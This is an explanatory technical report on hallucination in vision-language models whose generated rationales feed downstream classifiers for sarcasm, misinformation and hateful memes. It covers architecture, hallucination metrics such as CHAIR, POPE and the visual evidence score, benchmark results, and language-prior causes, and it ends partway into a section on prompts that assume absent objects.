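# Hallucination in vision-language models and how classifiers can limit the damage from generated text

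## How a vision-language model's text reaches a classifier

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text. Given a photograph and a question, it can describe the scene, read out a street sign or explain a joke. Its text sometimes includes details that the image does not support, such as a dog in a room without one. Researchers call this hallucination.

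Researchers who build detectors for false news, hateful memes and sarcasm often have a vision-language model write about a post, then pass its text to a second, smaller model that classifies the post. A person who gets a faulty description can look at the picture and correct it, but another program does this less reliably, so an invented detail can lead to a wrong decision about the post.

*Think Twice Before You Judge* (Jana, Kundu and Singh, 2025) gives an easy example of sarcasm in which a post complains that there are no cabs, but its photo shows a street full of them. In an invented extension of this example, a vision-language model describes the photo as an empty street and concludes that the writer is sincerely annoyed. The classifier must then judge the post using both the photo and a description that contradicts it.

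### From picture to words

*Can Large Vision-Language Models Understand Multimodal Sarcasm?* (Wang, Zhang and Jing, 2025) lists the usual parts of a vision-language model: an image encoder, a text decoder (the language model) and a module that aligns the two.

The image encoder is a neural network that turns the picture into lists of numbers called vectors, or embeddings. Training gives similar content similar vectors. Encoders commonly produce one vector for each patch of the picture. *SEAF* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a sarcasm detector, uses an encoder called CLIP to get one vector for the whole image and 49 more for the cells of a 7-by-7 grid. In the cab photo, one cell might hold part of a yellow door and another a bit of sky. CLIP also has a text encoder, and its training brings the vectors of a picture and its matching caption closer together. The angle between a sentence's vector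 and a picture's vector therefore roughly measures how well the sentence fits the picture.

A language model can't use these image vectors directly, because it works on embeddings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The connecting layer maps the image vectors into the same space as those embeddings. *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (Tzelepi and Mezaris, 2025) describes how MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, does this with a single projection layer. The image encoder and the language model are "frozen", meaning that training doesn't change their parameters. The projection layer multiplies each image vector by a learned matrix, and the language model can then process the result much as it processes a word.

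Information moves between words and image patches through an operation called attention. The standard formula, which Jana and colleagues also use inside their own classifier, is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Learned matrices turn the embeddings into queries (the rows of Q), keys (K) and values (V). The model takes the dot product of each query with every key to get a score for each pair, and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key, to keep the scores in a manageable range. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. When the next word is about traffic, the patches with cars in them ought to get large weights, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

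Softmax replaces each score z with exp(z) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

At each step, the language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The street is" and the only likely next tokens are "full", "empty" and "wet", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. A system that draws at random from these probabilities will write "empty" about one time in four. Researchers can instead have the system always take the most likely token. The output is then repeatable but can still be false, because the wrong word will have the highest score for some photos.

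The chosen token joins the text and the process starts again. Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradigm Shift*, a survey of fake news detection, give the probability of a whole text as a product. Leaving out their terms for outside evidence, it is

P(R | x) = P(r₁ | x) · P(r₂ | r₁, x) · … · P(r_L | r₁ … r_(L−1), x)

where x is the input and r₁ to r_L are the tokens. Every token depends on the picture and on all the text before it. Once "empty" is in the text, it is part of the input for everything that comes after, and a continuation like "which fits the complaint" becomes more likely. Ordinary generation has no step that goes back and deletes a word.

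Training adjusts all the learned matrices to lower a number called the training loss. For a language model, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the training text. For a classifier, p is the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 2.3 when it gives 10%, so training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

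### The second model

The second model is a downstream classifier, which researchers train on labelled examples to make the final decision about the post. It can be very small. In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) ran 3,375 experiments with detectors that take only the original image and text as input. Frozen encoders produced one embedding for the image and one for the text, and the researchers trained only a small "head" on top, such as logistic regression. Joining the two embeddings end to end before the head worked best on average. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 16.9 points on average, while removing the text lowered it by 5.8. These classifiers depend heavily on the content of the image, which hallucinated text misdescribes.

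In the two-stage arrangement, the classifier receives a third input, a rationale generated by the vision-language model, along with the article's text and image. *DIFAR* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a misinformation detector, illustrates the general method. The vision-language model receives the text and image and writes a rationale that describes them and argues for a decision. An encoder turns the rationale into an embedding, which the classifier combines with the embeddings of the article. DIFAR uses five prompts to generate the rationale, covering sentiment, propaganda tactics, objects in the image, a description of the image, and the match between image and text. Each prompt has two turns. The model first writes an analysis, then uses it to reach a verdict on whether the article is real or fake and defends that verdict. DIFAR encodes the article and the rationales sentence by sentence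 and averages the results, partly because some encoders accept no more than 77 tokens.

Sarcasm detectors use the same scheme. Jana and colleagues prompt the model Qwen2-VL-7B three times, with the image only, with the text only, and with both. Each time it returns a label, 1 or 0, and a rationale. The model would thus process the photo of the cabs in two separate calls, and the empty street could appear in one rationale but not the other. A small learned function, called a gate, then sets how much weight the rationales get.

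Some systems use the vision-language model for descriptions rather than arguments. To detect hateful memes, Tzelepi and Mezaris have MiniGPT-4 write ten short descriptions of each meme and name ten emotions it evokes. They average the embeddings within each group of ten, join the two averages to the embeddings of the image and its caption, and train a three-layer head on the result. In SEAF, the vision-language model is not allowed to judge sarcasm or guess the author's intent. Background facts about people and events go into the classifier's text input, while descriptions of the image are used only to compute their similarity to the image. The description "an empty street" would presumably lower one similarity score for the cab photo, but the classifier would never receive the text.

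### Why the vision-language model does not decide alone

Two empirical measures support using a classifier as a second stage, although a model that can argue for a verdict could also give the verdict itself.

Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. F1 concerns one class, say "sarcastic", and combines precision (the share of posts flagged as sarcastic that really are) with recall (the share of sarcastic posts that the system flags):

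F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, and where every post gets exactly one label it equals accuracy.

Accuracy and F1 can both make a model look better than it is. Wang and colleagues tested models on 2,409 Twitter posts, 959 of them sarcastic. A program that labeled every post sarcastic would have an accuracy of 39.8% and an F1 of 56.9. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, did barely better, with 41.1% and 57.4. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had an accuracy of 65.9%, compared with 60.2% for a program that labeled no posts sarcastic.

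For misinformation, the DIFAR study compared GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, with three small trained detectors on four datasets. The scores are micro-F1:

| Dataset | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, a few examples in the prompt | Trained detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit | 78.1 | 78.9 | 86.0–87.4 |
| FakeNewsNet | 84.0 | 80.3 | 85.7–86.8 |
| FineFake | 75.3 | 77.3 | 75.7–76.2 |
| MMFakeBench | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2–85.4 |

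The evidence for training is strongest on Fakeddit, which has the widest gap. On FineFake there is hardly any gap, and GPT-4o with a few examples scores slightly higher. Scores also vary by roughly one to three points between test folds, so the differences on FakeNewsNet and MMFakeBench are not large either.

GPT-4o is old by now, so tests of models from 2026 matter more, and these models still trail trained detectors on sarcasm. The SEAF paper uses MMSD3.0, a set of posts with two to four images each. Without training on the task, GPT-5.4 reached 73.9% accuracy and GLM-4.6V, the best of the untrained models, reached 75.2%. Earlier trained detectors that use both image and text scored between 77.6% and 83.4%. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 80.0% after training on the text alone. *Dynamic Gated Cross-Modal Fusion with Sarcastic-aware Contrastive Regularization for Multimodal Sarcasm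 Detection* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.9% for GPT-5.4 on the single-image set MMSD2.0, against 79.4% to 86.8% for earlier trained detectors and 89.7% for its own.

Hateful images show a similar pattern. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images with cartoon-like characters, untrained GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.864 and a recall of 0.761, which implies a precision close to 1. The model therefore almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed about a quarter of the hateful images. A trained detector reached 0.979. *AHA-Memes* (2026), on Arabic memes, also found that untrained models miss many hateful cases, while the best trained ones catch about two-thirds.

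The trained detector in *AnimalFarm* is itself a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, with further training on the task. Training on labelled cases gives the better results in these comparisons, and the trained model need not be a separate small classifier. One could train the vision-language model and skip the second stage. Jana and colleagues object that this is expensive for large models, which is a fair practical point but isn't evidence about which approach is more accurate.

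Some of the trained detectors' lead over untrained models comes from training on thousands of posts from the same collection as the test, because a detector can learn that collection's quirks. The original MMSD sarcasm dataset had hashtags and emojis that occurred mostly in one class, and a text-only RoBERTa scored 94.0% on it. On the cleaned version, MMSD2.0, the same kind of model scored 79.7%. SEAF's score also drops, from 86.8% on MMSD3.0 to 67.4% on SarcNet, a Chinese and English dataset it was not trained on.

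Figures from different papers are also hard to compare. *Probabilistic Concept Graph Reasoning for Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports 58.8% accuracy on MMFakeBench for GPT-5, from 2025. That is ahead of three of eight earlier trained detectors but well behind the best, at 74.1%. DIFAR reports 80.9 for the older GPT-4o on the same benchmark. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the test conditions must differ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *MMFact* that different preprocessing and extra resources make results in this field hard to compare. Only differences within a paper mean much. Models stronger than GPT-5.5 have also come out since these tests.

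Still, for the models tested, the verdict given without training for the task is usually the weaker one, often by a lot. MiniGPT-4 misjudged 1,089 of the 3,013 training memes in one of the datasets used by Tzelepi and Mezaris. They then made use of these errors by treating the misjudged memes differently in training.

Generated text can raise or lower a trained classifier's score by a few points. Qwen3-VL-8B, which writes the text for SEAF, scores 65.3% on MMSD3.0 when it classifies by itself, and the classifier that uses its text scores 86.8%. Most of that difference comes from training. When Wan and colleagues left the generated background out of SEAF's text input, macro-F1 fell by only 2.3 points. In the DIFAR experiments on Fakeddit, Wan and colleagues' rationales raised one detector, COOLANT, from 86.4 to 90.8, but rationales from an earlier method, EARAM, lowered a CLIP-based detector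 from 86.0 to 82.6.

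## What counts as a hallucination and how often it happens

A hallucination is a statement that a vision-language model presents as a description of an image but that the image does not support. Such a statement can be plausible or even true. A rationale that contains no hallucinations can still support the wrong verdict.

### Objects, attributes and relations

The clearest case of hallucination is when a model describes an object that isn't in the image. A model can also give a real object the wrong attribute, such as its color or number, or misstate how real objects are related, for instance by saying the wrong person is holding the umbrella. Errors tend to come in groups, so a model that invents a dog may also describe its brown coat and leash. In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026)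 include under "object hallucination" the attributes, counts, actions and relations that a model makes up around an object that isn't there.

*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes real examples from rationales about memes. One rationale described a Santa hat on a sitcom character who wears a checked bonnet, and gave "4 replies" for a post with 461 comments. Another described two knights in armor as stone statues. Wang and colleagues classify the statue error as a wrong relation because the main character stands in front of the two figures, but it could equally be classified as a wrong object. Rates for a single kind of error therefore depend somewhat on how researchers classify the cases.

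*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes a different distinction, calling an object hallucination "intrinsic" if the image shows that the object is absent and "extrinsic" if the image doesn't show whether it is there. A dog described as lying on a visibly empty rug is intrinsic, and one described as standing behind a closed door is extrinsic. This report counts both as hallucinations because the image gives no evidence for either dog.

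### Errors of other kinds

Suppose a rationale correctly identifies the Eiffel Tower in a photo but gives its opening year as 1920. The tower opened in 1889, so this is a false claim about the world, which one would check in an encyclopedia, not in the photo. A model can also describe a picture correctly but misinterpret it. For example, it might accurately describe a street full of cabs but take someone's complaint about a lack of cabs as sincere. Other text is accurate but irrelevant, like a remark about the clouds above the cabs.

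Many researchers use "hallucination" more broadly. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations into object, instruction and knowledge errors, so a made-up historical fact counts toward the same total as a dog that isn't in the image. Similar hallucination rates in two papers may therefore cover quite different errors.

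Misperception and misinterpretation are worth distinguishing because both are common. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed answers from 24 models on 522 visual puzzles by cause. Errors about things visible in the image, such as size or facing direction, make up 53%. Another 41% are failures to infer something the image implies but doesn't show, such as a hidden quantity, and 5% are errors of abstract reasoning. The puzzles target intuitive visual reasoning, so the proportions could differ for ordinary rationales.

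### Three borderline cases

A photo shows wet pavement and open umbrellas, and the rationale includes the sentence "it is raining". No drops are visible, but most people who looked at the photo would accept the sentence, and "support" can reasonably include that much inference. It can't include as much as "she missed her bus because of the rain" requires. A judge has to decide how much inference to allow between these two cases, and different judges will set different limits.

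A detail can also be true but not visible. The rationale about the sitcom *Red Dwarf* correctly named Chris Barrie as the actor who plays the character. The screenshot has no actor credit, so Wang and colleagues count the name as a hallucination. Under the definition used here, it is a true claim about the world, and would be a hallucination only if the model wrote that the name appears in the picture. Wang and colleagues' stricter rule is hard to apply consistently. In another of their examples, the model mistook the Marvel villain Thanos for a video game hero, and the correction names Thanos, which also takes knowledge from outside the picture. True background can also help a classifier, as in the sarcasm detector SEAF.

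The third case is a detail prompted by a misleading question or instruction. If someone asks what color the dog's collar is and the photo has no dog, the answer "red" is a hallucination, even though the user brought up the dog. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, at first correctly identified a picture as having no car. After the researchers changed the picture's style and added distracting instructions, its answer was that the picture had one.

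Misleading prompts matter for misinformation because a false news post is itself one. Suppose a model is given a photo of football fans with the caption "protesters in Paris". If its rationale describes the fans as protesters, it has taken the claim it was supposed to check from the caption and presented it as something visible in the photo.

In the extreme case, a model describes an image it was never given. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested frontier models on visual questions after removing the images, and most models confidently described the missing image 90–100% of the time. The paper treats this "mirage effect" as separate from hallucination because the model makes up the entire input rather than adding details to a real one. A two-stage detector could therefore produce a complete, normal-looking rationale even if the image failed to upload.

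### Counting invented objects

The first widely used measure, CHAIR, comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It relies on COCO, a collection of everyday photos in which people have marked and named the objects. A program picks out the object words in a generated caption and compares them with the known contents of the photo. There are two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

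CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

CHAIRᵢ and CHAIRₛ can differ a lot for the same model. Ren and colleagues measured LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO images and got 13.8% for CHAIRᵢ and 49.4% for CHAIRₛ. If each mention had an independent 13.8% chance of being wrong, a text with four or five mentions would have about a 50% chance of containing an error.

CHAIR covers only objects, and it depends on complete annotations. If nobody has labelled the dining table in a photo, CHAIR counts a correct mention of the table as a hallucination. The 2018 paper therefore combines object labels with captions written by people, and reports that using either source alone overstates the hallucination rate.

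*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) also found that CHAIR changes with the wording of the instruction and favors short captions. The paper proposes a replacement, POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and scores the answers by accuracy, precision, recall and F1. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes POPE's three sets of questions about absent objects. The random set draws on any absent object, the popular set on objects that are frequent overall, and the adversarial set on objects that often occur together with those in the picture. For a street full of cabs, an adversarial question might be about a traffic light. A model that relies on associations learned in training is most likely to answer yes to adversarial questions.

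Accuracy depends on the mix of present and absent objects in the test. The 2026 paper's additional test uses one present and three absent objects per image, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time.

POPE is easy to run and score, but it covers only what the tester asks about. A model's written rationale can also contain errors that a tester would be unlikely to ask about, such as invented hats or gestures and misread captions.

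### Checking every statement

*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) splits the generated text into small statements and checks each one against the image. Wang and colleagues apply this method to rationales and call the result the visual evidence score.

The process has three steps. A language model, Qwen3-32B, first goes through the rationale and tags each part as description or analysis. It then breaks the descriptive parts into separate statements about entities, relations, colors, counts and other attributes. Finally a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, looks at the image and answers yes or no for every statement. For a rationale r about an image I, with n statements e₁ to eₙ, the score is

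VES(r, I) = (1/n) · Σ s(eᵢ, I)

where s is 1 if the checker answers yes and 0 if it answers no. The researchers average the scores of all rationales in a dataset and report them on a scale from 0 to 100.

To score a rationale by hand, suppose the photo in the cab example shows a woman in a red coat at the curb, with a long line of yellow cabs passing in front of her. The vision-language model writes: "A woman in a red coat stands with her dog by an almost empty street. Two yellow cabs are behind her. She can't get a ride, so the complaint is sincere." The last sentence is analysis and drops out. The rest gives nine statements:

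| Statement | Kind | Supported by the photo |
|---|---|---|
| There is a woman | object | yes |
| Her coat is red | attribute | yes |
| She stands by a street | relation | yes |
| The street is almost empty | attribute | no |
| There is a dog | object | no |
| There are cabs | object | yes |
| The cabs are yellow | attribute | yes |
| There are two cabs | attribute | no |
| The cabs are behind her | relation | no |

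The photo supports five of the nine statements, so the score is 5/9, or 56%. The score depends on how the language model splits the text. If it had kept "two yellow cabs are behind her" as one statement, the photo would support three of six, for a score of 50%.

All statements also count equally, although calling the street almost empty could lead to a wrong decision about sarcasm and mentioning the dog probably wouldn't. Omissions don't lower the score, so "A woman stands by a street" would score 100 despite leaving out the cabs, which are the point of the post. The sentence about the ride draws the wrong conclusion, but it doesn't affect the score either.

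### How often rationales about memes hallucinate

A November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on how often generated rationales contain hallucinations. It examines safety guards, which are models that decide whether content is harmful. Each guard writes a rationale about a meme, then judges the meme harmful or not harmful. The guards have no separate downstream classifier, but their rationales are the same type that such classifiers read.

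The memes come from four datasets: Harm-C (on COVID-19), Harm-P (on US politics), MAMI (on misogyny) and PrideMM (on the LGBTQ+ movement). Five models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the rationales. In the baseline condition, the prompt asks the model to describe the image, explain step by step why the meme is or isn't harmful, and give a verdict. With this direct prompting, the models had these visual evidence scores:

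| Model | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.3 | 76.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.1 | 74.5 | 80.6 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.5 | 73.4 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 85.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.8 | 72.5 | 78.4 | 72.8 |

The two Qwen2.5-VL models range from 69.1 to 81.4, so in an average rationale the checker rejected roughly a fifth to a third of the visual statements. The larger model (the number in the name gives its parameters in billions) scored 0.8 to 4.2 points lower than the smaller one across the four datasets. The newer Qwen3.5-27B also scored below the 7B model on all four. Qwen3-VL-32B beat the smaller Qwen3-VL model on every dataset, but it was also the checker, so it judged its own descriptions in that row. If it mistook a bleach bottle for cough drops when writing, it may well make the same mistake when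 checking.

Wang and colleagues compared eight more elaborate methods with direct prompting, though not every method on every model. Three of them add steps of reasoning in text:

- U-CoT+ turns the meme into a written description and then reasons from the description, following guidelines.
- MIND retrieves similar memes, derives rules from them, and has two copies of the model debate before a judge.
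- ALARM collects memes that are easy to classify and works out cues from contrasting pairs.

The other five methods (Visual CoT, DyFo, ZoomEye, DeepEyes and Thyme) let the model look at the image more closely, mainly by cropping and zooming.

Accuracy often rose while grounding fell. On Harm-C with the 7B model, U-CoT+ improved accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered the visual evidence score by 9.4, to 63.9. With the 32B model, accuracy rose 12.1 points and the score fell 10.0. The lowest score in the study is 51.4, for U-CoT+ with Qwen3.5-27B on Harm-C. The checker rejected nearly half the statements in that case, yet accuracy was still 4.5 points above direct prompting.

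U-CoT+ is an unfavorable example. The study used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to compare seven of the methods with direct prompting on the four datasets. The visual evidence score fell in 25 of the 28 comparisons, mostly by less than three points, and accuracy rose in 19 of those 25. Thyme is more typical of the weak connection between accuracy and the visual evidence score. It raised accuracy by 6.9 to 14.4 points, the most of any method on this model, while its visual evidence scores stayed within two points of the baseline.

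Zooming in didn't reliably improve poor descriptions. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, ZoomEye lowered the score by 11.9 to 15.5 points. This could be partly because the models often don't use their tools. With DyFo, Qwen2.5-VL-7B called a visual tool for only 21% to 28% of the memes in the three datasets where Wang and colleagues counted tool use, and many of its crops still contained most of the picture.

Errors were more frequent for attributes and relations than for what the study calls "visual" facts. The grouping is a little odd, because "attributes" covers only colors and counts, while "visual" covers objects and all other attributes. Still, the broad pattern is believable. A model is more likely to find the person in a meme than to describe correctly what that person is doing. In harmful memes, who does what to whom usually matters most.

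### Harm blamed on the wrong thing

Wang and colleagues score interpretation separately. They call these errors "safety attribution hallucination", but under the definition used here they are wrong interpretations. A language model reads the rationale without the image, under instructions to assume that every visual statement is true, and looks for three errors. Over-flagging (OF) means inventing a harm in a harmless meme. Under-flagging (UF) means describing harmful content and then explaining it away as innocent. Misattribution (MA) means correctly calling a meme harmful but naming the wrong target, type of harm or stance. With each error expressed as a rate, the safety attribution score is

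SAS = 1 − (OF + UF + MA) / 3

With direct prompting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 72.7 to 80.7 across the four datasets, and the 32B version scored 80.5 to 89.4. The larger model was better on every dataset, by 6.8 to 13.5 points. The extra size seems to have improved how the model interpreted images but not how it described them.

Misattribution can be common. On PrideMM, Qwen3-VL-8B named the wrong stance for 45% of the memes it correctly called harmful, and Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 33%. Scoring only the verdicts would count all of these responses as correct.

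The researchers computed these figures only on rationales without any visual error. If a quarter of statements fail, long rationales without an error may be rare and are probably not typical. Some results for particular methods are exactly 50.0 or 100.0, which suggests that few cases remained.

The paper concludes that models invent harm more often than they overlook it. Its results for the two Qwen3-VL models support this on Harm-C and Harm-P, but on MAMI and PrideMM the models explained harm away more often than they invented it. The count also excludes rationales in which the model never notices the harmful element.

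### What the checker gets wrong

All the visual evidence scores depend on another vision-language model that can itself make mistakes. Let p be the true share of supported statements, a the share of supported statements that the checker accepts, and b the share of unsupported ones that it wrongly accepts. Then

measured score = a · p + b · (1 − p)

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a measured score of 73.3 on Harm-C, but the true share of good statements depends on the checker's error rates. If the checker accepts 95% of the good statements and 30% of the bad ones, the true share is 67%. If a stricter checker accepts 85% of the good and 5% of the bad, the same score implies a true share of 85%. These error rates are made up but not extreme, and the first case has more than twice as much hallucination as the second.

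Jing and colleagues report that their scores correlate highly with human judgments, but they tested descriptions by 2023 models, and memes are harder because of their small text, film stills and in-jokes. Wang and colleagues do not report having people verify their checker's decisions on memes. They note that the image in one of their examples was too blurry for them to read the captions, so they followed the checker's decision.

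Other studies suggest that automatic checkers raise many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues compared their metrics with human annotators. One metric, much like the visual evidence score, splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one. It matched the annotators' judgments 64% of the time, with a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.61. That recall and F1 imply a precision of about 0.46, so the annotators considered more than half of the answers it flagged to be fine. A simpler metric, in which a GPT model grades the whole answer from 0 to 10, matched the annotators' judgments 80% of the time.

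In *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini was tested on finding hallucinated words in captions of aerial photos. With reasoning, its precision was 65% and its recall was 76%, but precision dropped to 40% without reasoning. *BEAR-Bench* (2026) used a vision-language model to detect hallucinated answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to difficult questions about documents. The detector's balanced accuracy was 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50. Both tasks are harder than checking whether a meme contains a common object such as a hat.

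False alarms by the checker would make the rationales look worse than they are. But the checker and the audited models all belong to the Qwen family, so they may share blind spots, which would make the rationales look better than they are. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward for grounded statements, it scored 94.5 to 97.8, so the checker can't be rejecting a large share of true statements in general. However, the model may have partly learned to write the kind of statement that this type of checker accepts.

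Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute levels. If a and b are the same for both methods, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by a − b, so the checker's errors can shrink a difference but not create one. The drop of 9.4 points for U-CoT+ would then be an underestimate. The assumption could fail if U-CoT+ writes statements that are harder to check, for example about hidden targets of hate.

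### Whether attention falls on the right place

In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) test whether a model's attention is on the traffic lights in an image when it processes the words "traffic lights". They gave 26 open models 1,000 images with fixed, accurate captions and compared the attention for each concept with a mask of the image region that shows it. Pointing accuracy measures how often the point with the most attention lies inside the mask. Average precision (AP) measures how well the whole attention map matches the mask across all cutoffs.

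The best pointing accuracy was 38.7% and the best AP was 31.2, compared with 5.7% and 5.8 for random maps. Models did best on objects and simple properties such as colors and edges. They did much worse on textures, materials and shapes, where every model pointed correctly less than a quarter of the time. Size again made little difference in the Qwen2.5-VL series, with an AP of 28.4 for the 7B model and 27.1 for the 32B model.

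These numbers are not hallucination rates, because the captions were correct. Attention is also only a rough indicator of what a model relies on, and the masks have flaws. When three people rated a sample of 500 results from the automatic labeling, 13% of the ratings were negative. Still, across 16 models, AP had a correlation of 0.70 with average scores on three hallucination benchmarks, which means the two share about half of their variation.

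### Rates for current models

The Qwen models in the safety-guard study are fairly small, and frontier models might hallucinate much less. Zhou and colleagues tested some frontier models in August 2026 on UniHall, a set of 2,170 questions about images. The table gives the percentage of answers that their general metric marked as hallucinated. They call "agreeing with a false premise" sycophancy.

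| Model | Existence of objects | Attributes | Relations | Agreeing with a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 31.5 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5 | 23.3 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0 | 28.6 | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 11.5 |

All five models made existence errors least often of the three visual kinds, which fits the results on memes. Large and small models differed only modestly, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B even had the lowest rates for existence and false premises. Across all categories, including knowledge, the rate was 27.7% for GPT-5.2 and 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Gemini's rates are probably overstated, because it writes long answers and this metric penalizes length. When Zhou and colleagues checked individual claims, they found that Gemini was not much worse than GPT.

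These rates come from hard questions. The researchers took many of them from earlier hallucination tests and edited some images to make them more difficult, so the quarter that GPT-5.2 got wrong is not an estimate of its error rate on ordinary descriptions. Posts with several photos are also hard. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5 answered 63.1% of questions correctly, and 29 models averaged 36.1%.

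OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The evidence on them comes from short answers to visual questions, which test perception rather than what a model writes in a free description. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but the best score of any model was only 45.3% for recognizing text in images, which is essential for understanding memes, and 50.0% for visual reasoning.

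*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models solve easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts with text or images, in groups of four close variants. Of 18 models, the top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try of every variant. The best result was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

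Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less there than with text. The exam is somewhat biased against the models because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that a model in a test panel had answered wrongly at least once.

A rationale contains many such details, and all of them have to be right. If a model were correct on 97% of its visual statements and its errors were independent, about a quarter of its ten-statement rationales would contain at least one hallucination.

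## Why the model writes what the image does not show

When a vision-language model chooses its next word, an invented detail can get the highest score because the preceding text makes it likely, or because the image vectors do too little to rule it out. Researchers disagree about which happens more often. The cause affects which remedies can work, because changing how the model picks words can't restore a detail that the image encoder has lost.

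### What usually appears together

A language model learns from its training text which things tend to occur together. Researchers call the resulting expectations about any scene the language prior, and measure it by running the model without the image. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. When asked for the number of dwarfs, LLaVA-1.5-13B outputs "seven" with or without the picture.

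An example with invented numbers shows how the prior can win. In the cab photo, a woman stands at the curb and yellow cabs pass by. The model has written "Next to the woman is a", and only three words are likely to follow. The scores are:

| Next word | Score without the image | Change due to the image | Score with the image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| suitcase | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 57% |
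| cab | 1.5 | +1.0 | 2.5 | 35% |
| dog | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 8% |

The image favors "cab" over "suitcase" by 1.5 points, so the model is using the photo. But the prior favors "suitcase" by 2 points, so "suitcase" scores half a point higher overall. These words are realistic because in one of the NoLan examples, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated a suitcase and a truck when shown a picture of a taxi.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a benchmark called HalluScope to separate such errors from failures of perception. It has two sets of 3,000 photos. For each photo, the researchers chose an object that is present, a random absent object, and an absent object that would fit the scene. To find the last one, they measured how strongly two objects a and b go together:

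PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if two objects appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. The researchers added up each candidate's PMI with everything in the photo, then chose the candidate with the highest total among those their automatic checks marked as absent. For a photo of a baseball game, the chosen object was a baseball cap, and the random object was a statue. Three questions are about whether each object is in the photo. A fourth is worded as if the absent object were there, such as "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

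The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one of the two sets. For the fourth question, an answer is correct if it rejects the false assumption.

| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
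| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |

Khayatan and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that the models perceive objects well, and from the third that learned associations cause most of the remaining errors. The third column doesn't fully support the second conclusion, because objects that fit a scene often resemble something in it, which makes them a harder test of perception too. It's easy to rule out a statue at a baseball game, but a batter's helmet looks a lot like a cap. Choosing objects that fit the scene also makes labeling mistakes more likely. If the automatic checks overlook a real cap, the cap is likely to be picked as the "absent" object, and a model that correctly answers "yes" is marked wrong.

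### Prompts that assume something absent

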